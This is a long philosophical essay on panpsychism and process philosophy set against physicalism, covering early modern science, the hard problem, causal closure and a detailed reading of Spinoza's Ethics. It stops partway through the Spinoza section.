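# Panpsychism and process philosophy against dead-matter physicalism: Spinoza, Leibniz, Bergson and Whitehead

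## What "dead matter" means and what the alternatives deny

Panpsychism is the view that mentality of some kind is fundamental and exists throughout nature. Process philosophy is the view that events and change are basic, and that lasting things are patterns in them. Both oppose the picture of "dead matter" that most science-minded philosophers have accepted since the seventeenth century. Dead matter has shape, size and motion and obeys laws, but has no experience, purpose or inner activity. On this view, minds came late, once some bodies had grown complex enough to produce them. The best-known alternatives come from Baruch Spinoza and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz in the early modern period, and from Henri Bergson and Alfred North Whitehead in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Each held that something mind-like is fundamental in nature, though they disagreed about what it was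 and about whether time and change are fundamental too.

### How matter lost its colours

Before the seventeenth century, people generally thought the physical world was full of qualities, with colours on the surfaces of things, tastes in food and smells in the air, as the philosopher Philip Goff recounts in *Galileo's Big Mistake* (Scientific American, 2019). Followers of Aristotle even thought the senses were most reliable about such qualities. They held that each sense has its own proper object, colour for sight and sound for hearing, and that we make mistakes more easily about size, shape and motion, which several senses share.

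The Italian astronomer Galileo Galilei reversed this ranking in *The Assayer* (1623). He wrote that nobody can read the book of the universe without knowing its language, mathematics, whose letters are triangles, circles and other figures. Later in the work, when he asked what heat is, he found that he could not conceive of a piece of matter without giving it a shape, a size relative to other things, a place, motion or rest, contact or no contact with other bodies, and a number. He felt no such need to think of it as red or white, bitter or sweet. He concluded that tastes, odours and colours are mere names when applied to the object, and that they exist only in consciousness and would disappear if the living creature were removed.

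Galileo illustrated this with tickling. A hand that passes over a marble statue and then over a living man moves and touches in the same way each time. The man feels a tickle under the knee or on the sole of the foot, but to Galileo it would be a serious error to say that the hand has a tickling quality in addition to its motion. He thought that colours and smells exist in bodies no more than the tickle exists in the hand. In his account, we taste and smell when small particles of various shapes and speeds strike the tongue or enter the nostrils, and we feel heat when fine, fast particles pass through us.

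This is the earliest known argument for the distinction between primary and secondary qualities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities in Early Modern Philosophy* (2022). Primary qualities, such as size, shape and motion, are supposed to exist in bodies whether or not anyone perceives them. Secondary qualities, such as colour, smell and warmth, exist only in the perceiver, or in bodies merely as powers to cause sensations. The terms came into use later, and the English philosopher John Locke gave the standard version of the distinction in 1689. Galileo's argument is weak as a proof. Being able to think of a stone without thinking of its colour does not show that the stone has none, and he put forward the step from tickles to colours as a belief. The argument was attractive because it came with a programme for explaining everything we perceive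 by shapes and motions.

In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), René Descartes stripped matter of still more properties. He asked readers to think of a pebble and leave out everything it could lose while remaining a body. Hardness goes first, because a melted or powdered pebble is still a body. Colour goes because some stones are transparent, and weight because fire is extremely light but people still count it as bodily. Heat and cold go for similar reasons. Only extension in length, breadth and depth remains. Descartes thought the idea of a space contains nothing more than this, so he identified body with space and denied that a vacuum is possible.

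Descartes's argument that colour is not in bodies is also hard to pin down. He never drew the distinction between primary and secondary qualities in those terms, and scholars struggle to find where he shows that heat as we feel it is absent from bodies. Some think his best case is that his mechanical physics explains everything without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on primary and secondary qualities notes that this settles the matter only for someone who also accepts Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more than an explanation needs.

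Isaac Newton, in *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, used a different test for basic qualities. He counted those that do not vary in degree and that belong to every body within reach of experiment: extension, hardness, impenetrability, the capacity to move, and inertia. This restored hardness, which Descartes had rejected. Newton also held that bodies gravitate in proportion to the quantity of matter in them, which physicists now call mass. He left out colour, for reasons he gives in the *Opticks*, whose 1718 edition The Newton Project has transcribed. He used prisms to separate sunlight into rays of single kinds, and found that no further refraction or reflection changed their colour. Red light looked red whether it came off gold, grass or a peacock's feather. He still held that "the Rays to speak properly are not coloured" and have only a power to stir up a sensation of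 colour, much as a ringing bell contains only a trembling motion.

The label "dead matter" fits Descartes better than it fits Newton. At the end of the *Opticks*, in a passage that the Internet Modern History Sourcebook reprints, Newton described hard, solid particles with inertia and passive laws of motion, but added that "active principles", such as gravity and whatever causes fermentation and cohesion, also move them. He called these principles general laws of nature and admitted that he did not know their causes. He attributed purposes to the intelligent agent who had created and ordered the particles, not to matter itself.

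### Where the missing qualities could go

Physics could now concentrate on shapes, motions and masses, but people still felt pain and saw colours, and someone had to explain where these qualities were. The Greek atomist Democritus had faced the same difficulty two thousand years earlier and had written that sweet, bitter and colour exist only by convention, while in reality there are atoms and the void. Galileo and Descartes took the less extreme view that these qualities exist in the soul.

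The result was dualism, the view that mind and matter are two different kinds of thing or property. In Descartes's version they are two kinds of substance, each able to exist without the other. Dualists accept both the new physics and the reality of experience, but they divide nature in two, which makes it hard to explain how the parts affect each other when a burn hurts or a decision moves an arm.

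Physicalism avoids that question by keeping only the material half. It holds that everything, minds included, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical facts. This picture is simple and unified, but its defenders must explain how matter without any experience in it could make up a creature that feels. The other way to keep nature unified is to deny that matter is as empty as Galileo and Descartes described it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* presents panpsychism as a middle way of this sort between physicalism and dualism, and describes a version of the same choice among the earliest Greek philosophers. Empedocles tried to explain all qualities in terms of earth, air, fire and water. Anaxagoras denied that anything really new could come from more basic ingredients, and held that there is a portion of everything in everything.

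Goff, himself a panpsychist, argues that the worldview Galileo founded makes a science of consciousness impossible, which seems too strong. Galileo set the sensory qualities aside so that he could describe the rest of nature mathematically, but that doesn't mean that science can never study them. Because physicists left these qualities out from the beginning, the success of physics alone is no evidence that they are unreal or that matter lacks them. Whitehead starts from the same history when he objects to splitting nature in two.

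### Experience and the hard problem

In this debate, a creature has "experience" if there is something it is like to be that creature, even if it cannot think, speak or know that it exists. Someone who scalds their tongue on coffee feels pain, for example, but most people assume that the coffee feels nothing. Contemporary philosophers usually call experience in this sense "consciousness", so even a very dim feeling counts as conscious.

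The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why there is any experience at all. In a text excerpted by the MIT Open Learning Library, the philosopher David Chalmers asks, "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" He writes that most people agree experience has a physical basis, but that there is no good explanation of why or how it arises from one.

### What panpsychists claim

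Most panpsychists today hold that at least some kinds of basic thing have mentality, and that every material object contains things of those kinds. Few believe that everything has a mind, which is what the word "panpsychism" literally means. On the more common view, a stone has parts with some kind of experience but may have none itself, just as a crowd of people with headaches does not have a headache. Other panpsychists, such as the nineteenth-century German philosopher Gustav Fechner and the American Josiah Royce, took a world-soul to be fundamental and everything else to be part of it, so they did not ascribe minds to the smallest bits of matter.

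Panpsychists don't usually say that electrons think, either. On the traditional analysis, a thought is an attitude to a proposition, such as believing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary or hoping that a war is over. Many philosophers doubt that animals have thoughts in this sense. Having experiences requires much less. A horse's experience is less rich than a human's, a mouse's is less rich still, and most panpsychists suppose that the series continues down to extremely simple experience in the basic constituents of matter. Panexperientialism is the form of panpsychism that takes experience, not thought, to be the basic mental feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on panpsychism reports that this is the form contemporary analytic philosophers take seriously, and that views on which thought is everywhere have had only occasional defenders.

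Whitehead and his followers use "consciousness" only for a late and sophisticated kind of experience. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy* explains, they hold that consciousness presupposes experience and not the reverse. So a Whiteheadian who says that an electron has experience without consciousness and a contemporary panpsychist who says that an electron is minimally conscious may not disagree about electrons, because they use the word "consciousness" differently.

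The careful definition also answers some objections, though not the serious ones. In an interview quoted in Closer To Truth's *Panpsychisms*, the American philosopher John Searle dismissed panpsychism, arguing that consciousness comes in separate units, yours and mine, and cannot be spread over the universe like a thin layer of jam. A panpsychist can agree that the units are separate and still say that there are far more of them than we thought. It is much harder to explain how small units could make up a large one.

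### Process philosophy

Process philosophers oppose the assumption, dominant in Western philosophy since Aristotle, that the basic units of reality are substances, which are fully what they are at any instant and change only by gaining or losing properties. They accept that the world contains stable objects, but they think this stability needs explaining and that ongoing activity explains it, as a river keeps its shape because different water keeps flowing through it. The river example comes from Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy* names as the founder of the approach.

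Panpsychism and process philosophy are different views, and neither implies the other. Readers often confuse the two because Whitehead held both and his school has nearly taken over the term "process philosophy". Spinoza held that everything in nature has a mental side, but his basic reality is a single eternal substance, and change belongs only to the things that depend on it. The American pragmatist John Dewey held that everything that exists is an event. He located meanings in the cooperative behaviour of human beings, and these views don't commit him to experience in atoms. The Internet Encyclopedia also counts David Hume, who was not a panpsychist, as a process philosopher, because he replaced the lasting self with a bundle of passing perceptions.

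| Philosopher | Main work | Basic unit of reality | What is mental about it | Are time and novelty basic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinoza (1632–1677) | *Ethics* (1677) | One infinite substance, God or nature | Thought is one of its attributes, so to every body there corresponds an idea | No. Substance is eternal and everything follows from it necessarily |
| Leibniz (1646–1716) | *Monadology* (1714) | Monads, simple substances without parts | Perceptions, many of them unconscious, and a striving from one to the next | Change is basic; time is derivative and nothing is really new |
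| Bergson (1859–1941) | *Matter and Memory* (1896) | Duration, a continuous change | The past carries on into the present, a minimal kind of memory | Yes, both |
| Whitehead (1861–1947) | *Process and Reality* (1929) | Actual occasions, momentary events | Each is an experience that takes account of its past, usually without consciousness | Yes, both |

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on process philosophy credits Leibniz with a fully developed process metaphysics, because an inner force drives each monad from state to state. But each monad follows a rule that God gave it in advance. Bergson and Whitehead also wanted the future to be open, but a philosopher can evidently make change fundamental without that.

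### The later history

The nineteenth century was the high point of panpsychism in the West. Besides Fechner and Royce, its adherents included Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, the mathematician William Clifford, the biologist Ernst Haeckel and, with some hesitation, William James. Whitehead published *Process and Reality* in 1929, but Western philosophers largely lost interest in panpsychism from the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on panpsychism suggests this was because physicalism dominated the philosophy of mind and because a general hostility to metaphysics lasted into the 1970s. Among the exceptions, Thomas Nagel published an argument for panpsychism in 1979 and Timothy Sprigge defended a version in 1983. Interest revived in the 1990s, mainly because philosophers were dissatisfied with physicalist accounts of consciousness. Chalmers treated panpsychism with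 sympathy in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), and David Ray Griffin restated Whitehead's version in *Unsnarling the World Knot* (1998). Panpsychists are now a growing minority among analytic philosophers. Closer To Truth cites two objections from 2021. The physicist Sean Carroll argued that known physics leaves no room for new mental influences, and the philosopher Yujin Nagasawa argued that panpsychism leads to a dead end because "even if it's true, we can't prove it."

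## The case for physicalism

Most philosophers and other theorists of consciousness think that it is purely physical and that modern science supports this view, as Hedda Hassel Mørch (2023) reports in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*. They have two main reasons. Scientists have repeatedly explained things without the special ingredient those things seemed to need, and physics seems to leave nothing for a non-physical mind to do.

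### Heat, chemical bonds and life

Many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. Nineteenth-century physicists explained the same facts by the motion of molecules and dropped the idea of a fluid. Chemical bonding took longer to explain. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad still argued that nobody could work out how a compound such as silver chloride behaves from what silver and chlorine do separately. Two years later Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule.

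Physical explanations have replaced non-physical ones most famously in the study of life. Vitalists held that living things contain a force or principle that ordinary matter lacks, and they had some evidence for it. In the early 1890s the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook apart the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. He reasoned that half a machine could not rebuild itself into a whole one, and concluded that something non-physical guided development. Biologists now explain his result by the genes in each cell and the chemical signals between cells. They gave up vital forces because they kept finding chemical mechanisms for growth, metabolism and inheritance, not because anyone proved such forces impossible.

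The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, used this history against the hard problem. He imagined a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth and self-repair are only the easy problems, and that solving them all would still leave out life itself. This vitalist fails to see that being alive consists in doing these things. Dennett thought people make the same mistake when they treat experience as something beyond what a brain does. When he listed what impressed him about his own consciousness, such as sinking feelings of foreboding and tears at a vivid memory, he found only abilities and reactions. He also complained that the vitalists at least had reproduction and metabolism to explain, while Chalmers had no independent evidence for making experience a basic feature of nature alongside mass and charge.

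Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, replied that there never was such a vitalist. Real vitalists doubted that a merely physical system could do what organisms do, and once biologists showed how, there was nothing left to explain. Driesch, for example, wanted to know how half an embryo could build a whole larva. Similarly, physicists had to explain why heat expands metals, starts fires and passes between bodies, and molecular motion explains all of that. It doesn't explain what warmth feels like, but they had left that question aside, as Galileo had. Panpsychists give the same answer, that the past successes explained behaviour and experience is not behaviour. Chalmers added that nobody postulates experience to explain something else, because experience itself needs explaining.

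Brian Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argues that Dennett's analogy still has merit and should make us sceptical. But Chalmers seems right that the analogy cannot settle the matter. Dennett would have to show separately that experience consists in abilities and reactions. His list doesn't show this, because it includes a feeling of foreboding, which is the sort of thing in dispute. The history of vitalism does count against the claim that a mental force pushes matter around. Such a force would be a cause of behaviour, as the vital force was supposed to be, and people who have looked for special causes of that kind have had little success.

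### The causal argument

Physicalists make this point more exact in what they call the causal argument. The version that the British philosopher David Papineau (1993) gives in *Philosophical Naturalism* runs roughly as follows:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause or, if chance plays a part, physical causes that fix its chances.
2. Mental states have physical effects.
3. Physical effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
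4. So mental states are physical, or at least nothing separate from physical states.

The first premise is causal closure, the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If you decide to lift your arm and it rises, your decision caused the movement, but by closure so did something physical, presumably some nerve cells firing. If these were separate causes, the movement would be like the death of a man hit at the same moment by a bullet and a bolt of lightning, either of which would have killed him. But nobody thinks your arm would have risen anyway if you hadn't decided to lift it. Papineau concludes that the decision and the firing are in some sense the same cause.

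One way out is epiphenomenalism, the view that brains cause experiences but experiences cause nothing physical. Papineau rejects this view because it implies that feeling thirsty never causes anyone to go to the fridge. It is also hard to see why someone's report of pain would be evidence of pain if the pain did not help cause the report. Daniel Stoljar considers that objection far from settled in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Physicalism* (2001).

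Panpsychists can also reply that the argument shows at most that mental causes are not additional to physical ones, and leaves open what physical causes are like in themselves. A panpsychist who takes experience to be the inner nature of physical things can accept all three premises, so the argument is a much bigger problem for dualists than for panpsychists of this kind.

### The evidence for closure

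Scientists have not always accepted closure. Descartes thought that the total quantity of motion, mass times speed, stays constant, but that this leaves the direction of motion open. On this view, the mind could steer particles in the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, without changing their speed. Physicists later found that momentum, which has a direction, also stays constant, which ruled out this kind of steering.

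Papineau gives the rest of this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). Newton's physics sets no limit on what forces there are, and early Newtonians accepted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. In the middle of the nineteenth century physicists adopted the conservation of energy. This still allowed mental forces, but they had to obey strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously could have added energy to the world. Many people supposed that the mind stores energy and releases it in action, hence the phrase "nervous energy". In Papineau's view, physiologists ruled this out in the twentieth century, when their detailed work on nerve cells found no sign of forces other than those that also act outside living bodies. He doesn't think that quantum mechanics changes this conclusion. If physical circumstances fix the chances of each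 outcome, a separate mind could make a difference only by altering those chances, and closure rules that out too.

Critics answer that people assume the brain is causally closed without having found that it is. Sophie Gibb, in *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum*, argues that the conservation laws don't establish closure even if all energy is physical. One would also have to assume, among other things, that a mind could affect a body only by changing or redistributing its energy or momentum. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* argues that the laws themselves are open to question, and gives the example of Bondi and Gold's steady-state universe, in which new matter keeps appearing. The appeal to conservation may also be circular. Energy conservation holds where the laws of nature stay the same over time. If something non-physical acted on a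 brain, conservation would fail in that brain but still hold everywhere else, so measurements made elsewhere cannot exclude it.

The conservation laws are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and the case for physicalism has to rest mostly on physiology. Papineau rests his case on the empirical claim that scientists will never need mental categories to explain how matter moves. If some physical events could be explained only by minds, he writes, physicists would not need expensive accelerators, because they could find plenty of unexplained phenomena inside people's heads. His claim is an extrapolation, since nobody has tracked every force in a working brain. But it is a reasonable one, and anyone who rejects it needs to explain where in the brain known physics would fail. Sean Carroll draws a similar conclusion from the known laws of particle physics.

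Stoljar finds a simpler argument more persuasive than the causal one. It is rational to let the methods of natural science guide our beliefs about what exists, and those methods lead to a physicalist picture. Many panpsychists would accept the first step but question the second, arguing that the founders of physics chose methods that leave experience out.

### What "physical" means

Most physicalists today would reject the label "dead matter". Older materialists believed in matter of the kind that the philosopher George Berkeley described in 1710, "an inert, senseless substance" with only extension, shape and motion. Newton's gravity was already hard to reconcile with this description, and modern physics is even harder to reconcile with it. Fields extend through apparently empty space and carry energy. A thin layer of oil heated evenly from below forms a regular pattern of circulating cells.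 A physicalist can agree that matter is active and organises itself without supposing that the oil feels anything. Physicalists have therefore given up "inert" but still hold that at least the basic constituents of things are senseless. This answers part of the process philosophers' complaint but does not address the panpsychists'.

Physics has changed so much that it is hard to say what "physical" means. Philosophers call this problem Hempel's dilemma, after Carl Hempel. If "physical" means what today's physics describes, physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete. If it means what an ideal future physics will describe, nobody knows what physicalism claims, and that physics might even include minds.

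Some physicalists reply that current physics is complete in the respects that matter, or that it is rational to think so. Stoljar objects that a property can be physical even if no true theory mentions it. For example, medieval physicists wrongly believed that a thrown stone carries impetus, but impetus would have been a physical property. Papineau starts from plain examples of physical effects, such as falling stones and moving arms, and defines physics as whatever science turns out to explain them fully. Closure is then true by definition, and the substantial claim is that this science will never need psychological terms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism*, he uses "physical" for whatever is not fundamentally mental or vital.

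This makes physicalism a clear claim, but it also means that physicalism rules out panpsychism by definition. Stoljar thinks that goes too far, because we can imagine a world, though a far-fetched one, whose basic properties are both mental and physical. Whether a panpsychist can also claim to be a physicalist therefore depends partly on how "physicalism" is defined. The factual disagreement is about whether the basic constituents of matter have experience.

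### Reductive, non-reductive and illusionist physicalism

Physicalists also disagree about how the mind depends on the brain. Strict reductive physicalists identify every mental property with a physical one, so being in pain just is having certain nerve fibres fire. The usual objection is that creatures with very different bodies could share a mental state. A being from another planet might think about the square root of two without anything like a human brain.

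Non-reductive physicalists therefore say that physical states realise mental states, and can do so in different ways in different creatures. They still hold that the physical facts fix the mental ones. The American philosopher David Lewis compared this to a picture made of dots. Two such pictures cannot differ in symmetry or clutter unless their dots differ somewhere. Critics such as Jaegwon Kim object that if the mental property is distinct from the physical one, the rising arm has two causes again. Non-reductive physicalists reply that the two causes are not independent, because the brain state is enough for the feeling. Despite the name, many of them accept reductionism in the broad sense, the view that facts about wholes, including minds, follow from facts about their physical parts and the laws governing them.

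Illusionists deny that we have the kind of experience that makes the hard problem hard. The philosopher Galen Strawson objected that merely seeming to have an experience is already an experience. In his 2018 reply, Dennett denied only that we are directly acquainted with special qualities of experience, an idea he called "a philosopher's illusion". The forum thread *What is Dennett's point against Strawson?* reproduces his reply.

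Chalmers sorts physicalists by whether they think explaining what the brain does would explain everything about consciousness. Dennett thought it would. Others agree with Chalmers that experience raises a further question, but think experience is identical with something physical. Many of them attribute the apparent mystery to the way we think about our own experiences.

### Where the science and the philosophers stand

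Neuroscientists have not settled the dispute. In 1902 Charles Minot wrote in *Science* that the time had come to treat consciousness as a "strictly biological problem". In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for its neural correlates, the brain activity that goes with conscious experience. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, describe a gradual shift from that search towards testable theories, but also a sense that the field has reached "an uneasy stasis". They cite one review that found over 200 distinct approaches to explaining consciousness. In another, which examined experiments on theories of consciousness, only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged a theory, 35 per cent were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions, and only 7 per cent tested more than one theory. They recommend collaborations between supporters of rival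 theories and more attention to what experiences are like.

A review from May 2026, *Illuminating consciousness*, still lists four positions that frame the field: physicalism, dualism, idealism (the view that everything is mental) and dual-aspect monism (the view that mind and matter are two sides of one reality). People who hold any of the four can expect experiences to go with particular kinds of brain activity, so the continuing disagreement is not surprising. It doesn't refute physicalism, because physical explanations can take decades to find. Biologists had no molecular account of heredity until the 1950s, sixty years after Driesch's experiments.

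Philosophers are divided as well. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) analyses the latest figures, which come from the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. Of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group, 1,785 completed it. On the mind, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32.1 per cent non-physicalism, while 15.9 per cent gave other answers. Asked about zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without experience, 16.4 per cent considered them inconceivable, 36.5 per cent conceivable but impossible, and 24.4 per cent possible. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer such figures as a guide to the truth, since it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on it.

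Panpsychism was not an option in the 2009 survey. *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) reports that about a quarter of the non-physicalists chose it in 2020, which is roughly 8 per cent of all respondents. Yet only 2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that particles are conscious. Some panpsychists may start from the universe as a whole, as Fechner and Royce did, and others may use "conscious" in Whitehead's narrower sense.

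## Spinoza: one substance that is both thought and extension

Baruch Spinoza died in 1677, and his friends published his main work, the *Ethics*, later that year. It is laid out like a geometry textbook, with definitions and axioms followed by numbered propositions and proofs. Scholars cite it by part and proposition, so 2p7 is the seventh proposition of Part 2, and 2p13s is the scholium, or explanatory note, to the thirteenth. Spinoza agreed with Descartes that bodies are extended things and that nothing about extension explains thought, but he denied that mind and body are therefore two separate things.

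### One substance

Spinoza defined a substance as something that exists in itself and that we can conceive without the concept of anything else. An attribute is what the intellect perceives as the essence of a substance, which amounts to a complete way of conceiving it. A mode is a modification of a substance. It exists in something else, and we have to conceive it through that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind* (2022) compares modes to a wrinkle in a rug or the fist that a hand makes. Nobody can understand what the wrinkle is without knowing what a rug is. For Spinoza, horses, stones and people are all modes.

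Spinoza argued that there is only one substance for them to be modes of. Suppose two substances had the same attribute. They could differ only in their modes, but a substance comes before its modes, so we should set the modes aside, and then nothing distinguishes the two. He concluded that no two substances share an attribute (1p5). He also thought that one substance cannot produce another, because things with nothing in common cannot be cause and effect. Existence must therefore belong to a substance's nature (1p7). He then defined God as a substance with infinitely many attributes and inferred that God exists (1p11). Any other substance would need an attribute that God already has, so God is the only substance (1p14).

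This God did not choose to make the world and has no free will. In *Spinoza's Panpsychism*, Martin Lin writes "Nature" with a capital letter instead.

The proof has a well-known weak point, which is that the same reasoning could start from a substance whose only attribute is extension. That substance would have to exist (1p7), and then God, who also has extension, could not exist (1p5). Spinoza's best answer, in the note to 1p11, is that a thing with more reality has more power to exist. It is hard to see why existence should depend on power. But a reader can reject the proof and still treat the single substance as a hypothesis about how mind and body are related.

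As a hypothesis, Spinoza's single substance has some appeal because it avoids a step that Descartes took too quickly. Descartes could conceive of his mind without his body and inferred that they were distinct substances. Spinoza replied in 1p10s that one thing may have two attributes, each of which we can conceive without the other. In 2p1 and 2p2 he argued that thought and extension are both attributes of God. He believed that God has infinitely many others and that we know only these two, for reasons that Lin calls obscure.

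### The circle and its idea

In 2p7 Spinoza claims that ideas have the same order and connection as things. His proof appeals to an axiom that knowledge of an effect depends on knowledge of its cause. If fire causes smoke, fully understanding the smoke depends on understanding the fire, so the ideas of the fire and the smoke stand in the same order as the fire and the smoke themselves.

In the note to 2p7, Spinoza makes the stronger claim that a body and the idea of that body are one and the same thing, expressed in two ways. His example is a circle that exists in nature and the idea of that circle in God. To explain the circle as an extended thing, we might mention the compass that drew it, the hand that moved the compass, the muscles in the arm, and so on without end. To explain the idea of the circle, we must trace it to another idea, and that idea to a third. Spinoza thought we would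 be following the same chain of causes both times. Lin takes this identity to be the clearest reason for the matching order, since a thing cannot differ from itself in its causes and effects. He describes Spinoza as a dualist about concepts but not about things.

Explanations cannot cross from one attribute to the other. In 3p2 Spinoza says that the body cannot make the mind think and the mind cannot make the body move. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this means a menacing intention does not explain why someone shakes a fist, and an injury does not explain a pain. The physical order is complete on its own, as physicalists also believe, and so is the mental order.

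Spinoza knew that people would find this incredible and would object that a human body could not build a temple unless a mind guided it. He answered that nobody had yet discovered what a body can do by the laws of nature alone, and that sleepwalkers do things that amaze them when they wake up. This reply shows only that his critics could not rule his view out. The later work on nerve cells that Papineau relies on gives it better support.

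The identity of mind and body is more problematic. An idea of a circle is about the circle, but a representation is usually distinct from what it represents, as a photograph of a bridge is distinct from the bridge. Commentators have offered several competing explanations of why a mind should represent the very thing with which it is identical, a problem raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

### From God's ideas to "animate" things

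Spinoza needed only a few more steps to conclude that everything has a mind. By 2p3, God has an idea of everything that follows from God's essence. By 2p11 and 2p13, the human mind is one of these ideas, the idea of a particular body that actually exists. Nothing in his argument so far requires that body to be human. In 2p13s he therefore says that his results apply equally to other individuals, all of which are "animate" (*animata*), though in different degrees. Lin thinks Spinoza chose this word partly because it resembles *animus*, one of his words for the mind.

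In this argument, the infinite intellect comes first and finite minds are parts of it. Spinoza is therefore often read as a forerunner of cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is the basic subject of experience.

The argument depends on the belief that nature contains an idea of everything. Someone who doubts this can deny that the stone has a mind without explaining how brains produce feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Margaret Wilson also objected that identifying my mind with another subject's idea is a confusion. If I think about Paris, my idea of Paris doesn't feel anything. Spinoza could reply that the infinite intellect consists of ideas such as my mind, so it isn't a separate person who looks at me. That removes the other subject, but it doesn't explain why any idea should be a subject of experience.

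### What makes an individual, and what sets its degree

If all individuals are animate, it matters which things count as individuals. After 2p13, Spinoza says that several bodies make up one individual when other bodies press them together or when their motions keep a fixed relation to one another. The individual lasts as long as this relation does, even if new parts of the same kind replace old ones, the parts grow or shrink in proportion, or the whole moves or stands still. A human body, for example, constantly takes in food and loses old matter but remains the same body.

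Individuals can also be parts of larger individuals. Spinoza extended this series to the whole of nature, which he regarded as one individual whose parts vary endlessly while it stays the same. He imagined a tiny worm in the blood, able to see the separate particles and taking each one for a whole. It would not realise that the blood as a whole determined how the particles moved, and he thought that we live in our part of the universe in much the same way.

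Many things meet this criterion, including cats and stones. A tightly packed crate of oranges seems to meet it too, because the crate presses the oranges together. Leibniz was much stricter about what counts as a real unity.

Spinoza holds that every individual strives, as far as it can, to persist in its being (3p6), and that this striving is its actual essence (3p7). He argues that nothing in a thing's own nature can destroy it, so destruction must come from outside and the thing must be opposed to it. A burning candle looks like a counterexample, although he could say that the flame is an external cause. A thing might also contain nothing that would destroy it, yet not actively resist destruction. Striving in this sense doesn't require planning or wanting anything; a stone strives when its parts hold together under a blow.

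In 2p13s Spinoza ranks minds by two measures. The more things a body can do or undergo at once, the more its mind can perceive at once. And the more a body's actions depend on itself alone, the more distinctly its mind can understand. Lin explains the second measure with an example. Suppose I can lift only 90 pounds and you help me lift 100. If I train until I can lift 99, I contribute more of the force when we next lift the weight together. Similarly, someone working out a proof depends less on their surroundings than someone reacting to a noise, and Spinoza thought the person working out the proof understands more distinctly.

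The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a difficulty in how Spinoza forbids physical explanations of mental facts, yet tells us to study the human body if we want to know how the human mind surpasses others. The best defence is probably that a complex body is a sign of a complex mind but not its cause. The mind has a complexity of its own because it is made up of many ideas (2p15).

### A stone, a worm and a person

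Suppose someone claps their hands near a stone, a worm and another person. As an extended thing, the stone responds as it does to any disturbance, with its parts staying together and passing the motion on. Lin, who uses the clap to compare a stone with a human body, notes that only the total energy of the sound wave affects the stone. Its state afterwards therefore contains very little information about the clap. Under the attribute of thought, there is an idea of the stone in that state, and this idea represents almost nothing of what happened outside the stone.

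A worm's body can do more. If the clap shakes the ground, the worm may pull itself in, and it also crawls towards damp soil or away from light. Its responses vary with what reaches it, so its mind has more perceptions and can tell more things apart. Spinoza also believed that such creatures have feelings of their own, writing in 3p57s that "we cannot doubt that brutes feel". He adds that the appetites of insects, fishes and birds differ as their natures differ, and that each lives content with its own nature.

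The person's ears and brain respond separately to the pitch, loudness and timing of the clap. Spinoza thought that the person's looking round is one event with two complete explanations. The explanation in terms of extension describes the sound wave, the nerves and the neck muscles. In terms of thought, the person perceives a noise, wants to know what made it, and so decides to look round.

What a person thinks of next depends on past experience. Spinoza gives the example of hoofprints in sand, which make a soldier think of a horseman and then of war, while a farmer thinks of a plough and a field. Earlier encounters have altered their bodies in different ways. A stone keeps few such traces, and on Spinoza's account its mind is correspondingly poor.

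### Does "animate" mean conscious?

Scholars disagree about whether Spinoza thought that the stone experiences anything. He rarely used the Latin words for "conscious" and never defined them.

One proposal explains consciousness through Spinoza's theory of ideas of ideas. By 2p20 and 2p21, God has an idea of my mind as well as an idea of my body, and this idea is united to my mind as my mind is to my body. In 3p9s Spinoza defines desire as appetite together with consciousness of it, which suggests that being conscious of a mental state means having an idea of it. Edwin Curley explained human consciousness in this way in 1969. But God has an idea of every idea, so there is also an idea of a stone's mind. Jonathan Bennett complained that this would be "absurdly excessive" as a theory of consciousness.

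Others think that consciousness comes in degrees. They rely on 5p39s, where Spinoza contrasts an infant, whose body can do very little and whose mind is conscious of almost nothing, with someone whose body can do a great many things. Don Garrett ties the degree of consciousness to a mind's power of thinking, and Steven Nadler ties it to complexity. Lin also accepts degrees, so on his view a stone is minimally conscious. But he admits that this explains how much an idea influences further thought better than it explains what it is like to have the idea.

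Oberto Marrama (2017), in *Consciousness, ideas of ideas and animation in Spinoza's Ethics*, rejects degrees of consciousness but accepts the consequence that Bennett found absurd. Against Garrett, he objects that sadness is a loss of power, yet we are quite conscious of being sad. Against Nadler, he argues that if consciousness were complexity, nobody could be conscious of a very simple idea. He reads 5p39s as a remark about what a mind knows, not how vivid its ideas are. An infant knows little of itself, of God or of other things, but it may be fully conscious of the few confused ideas it has, and the same would be true of a stone.

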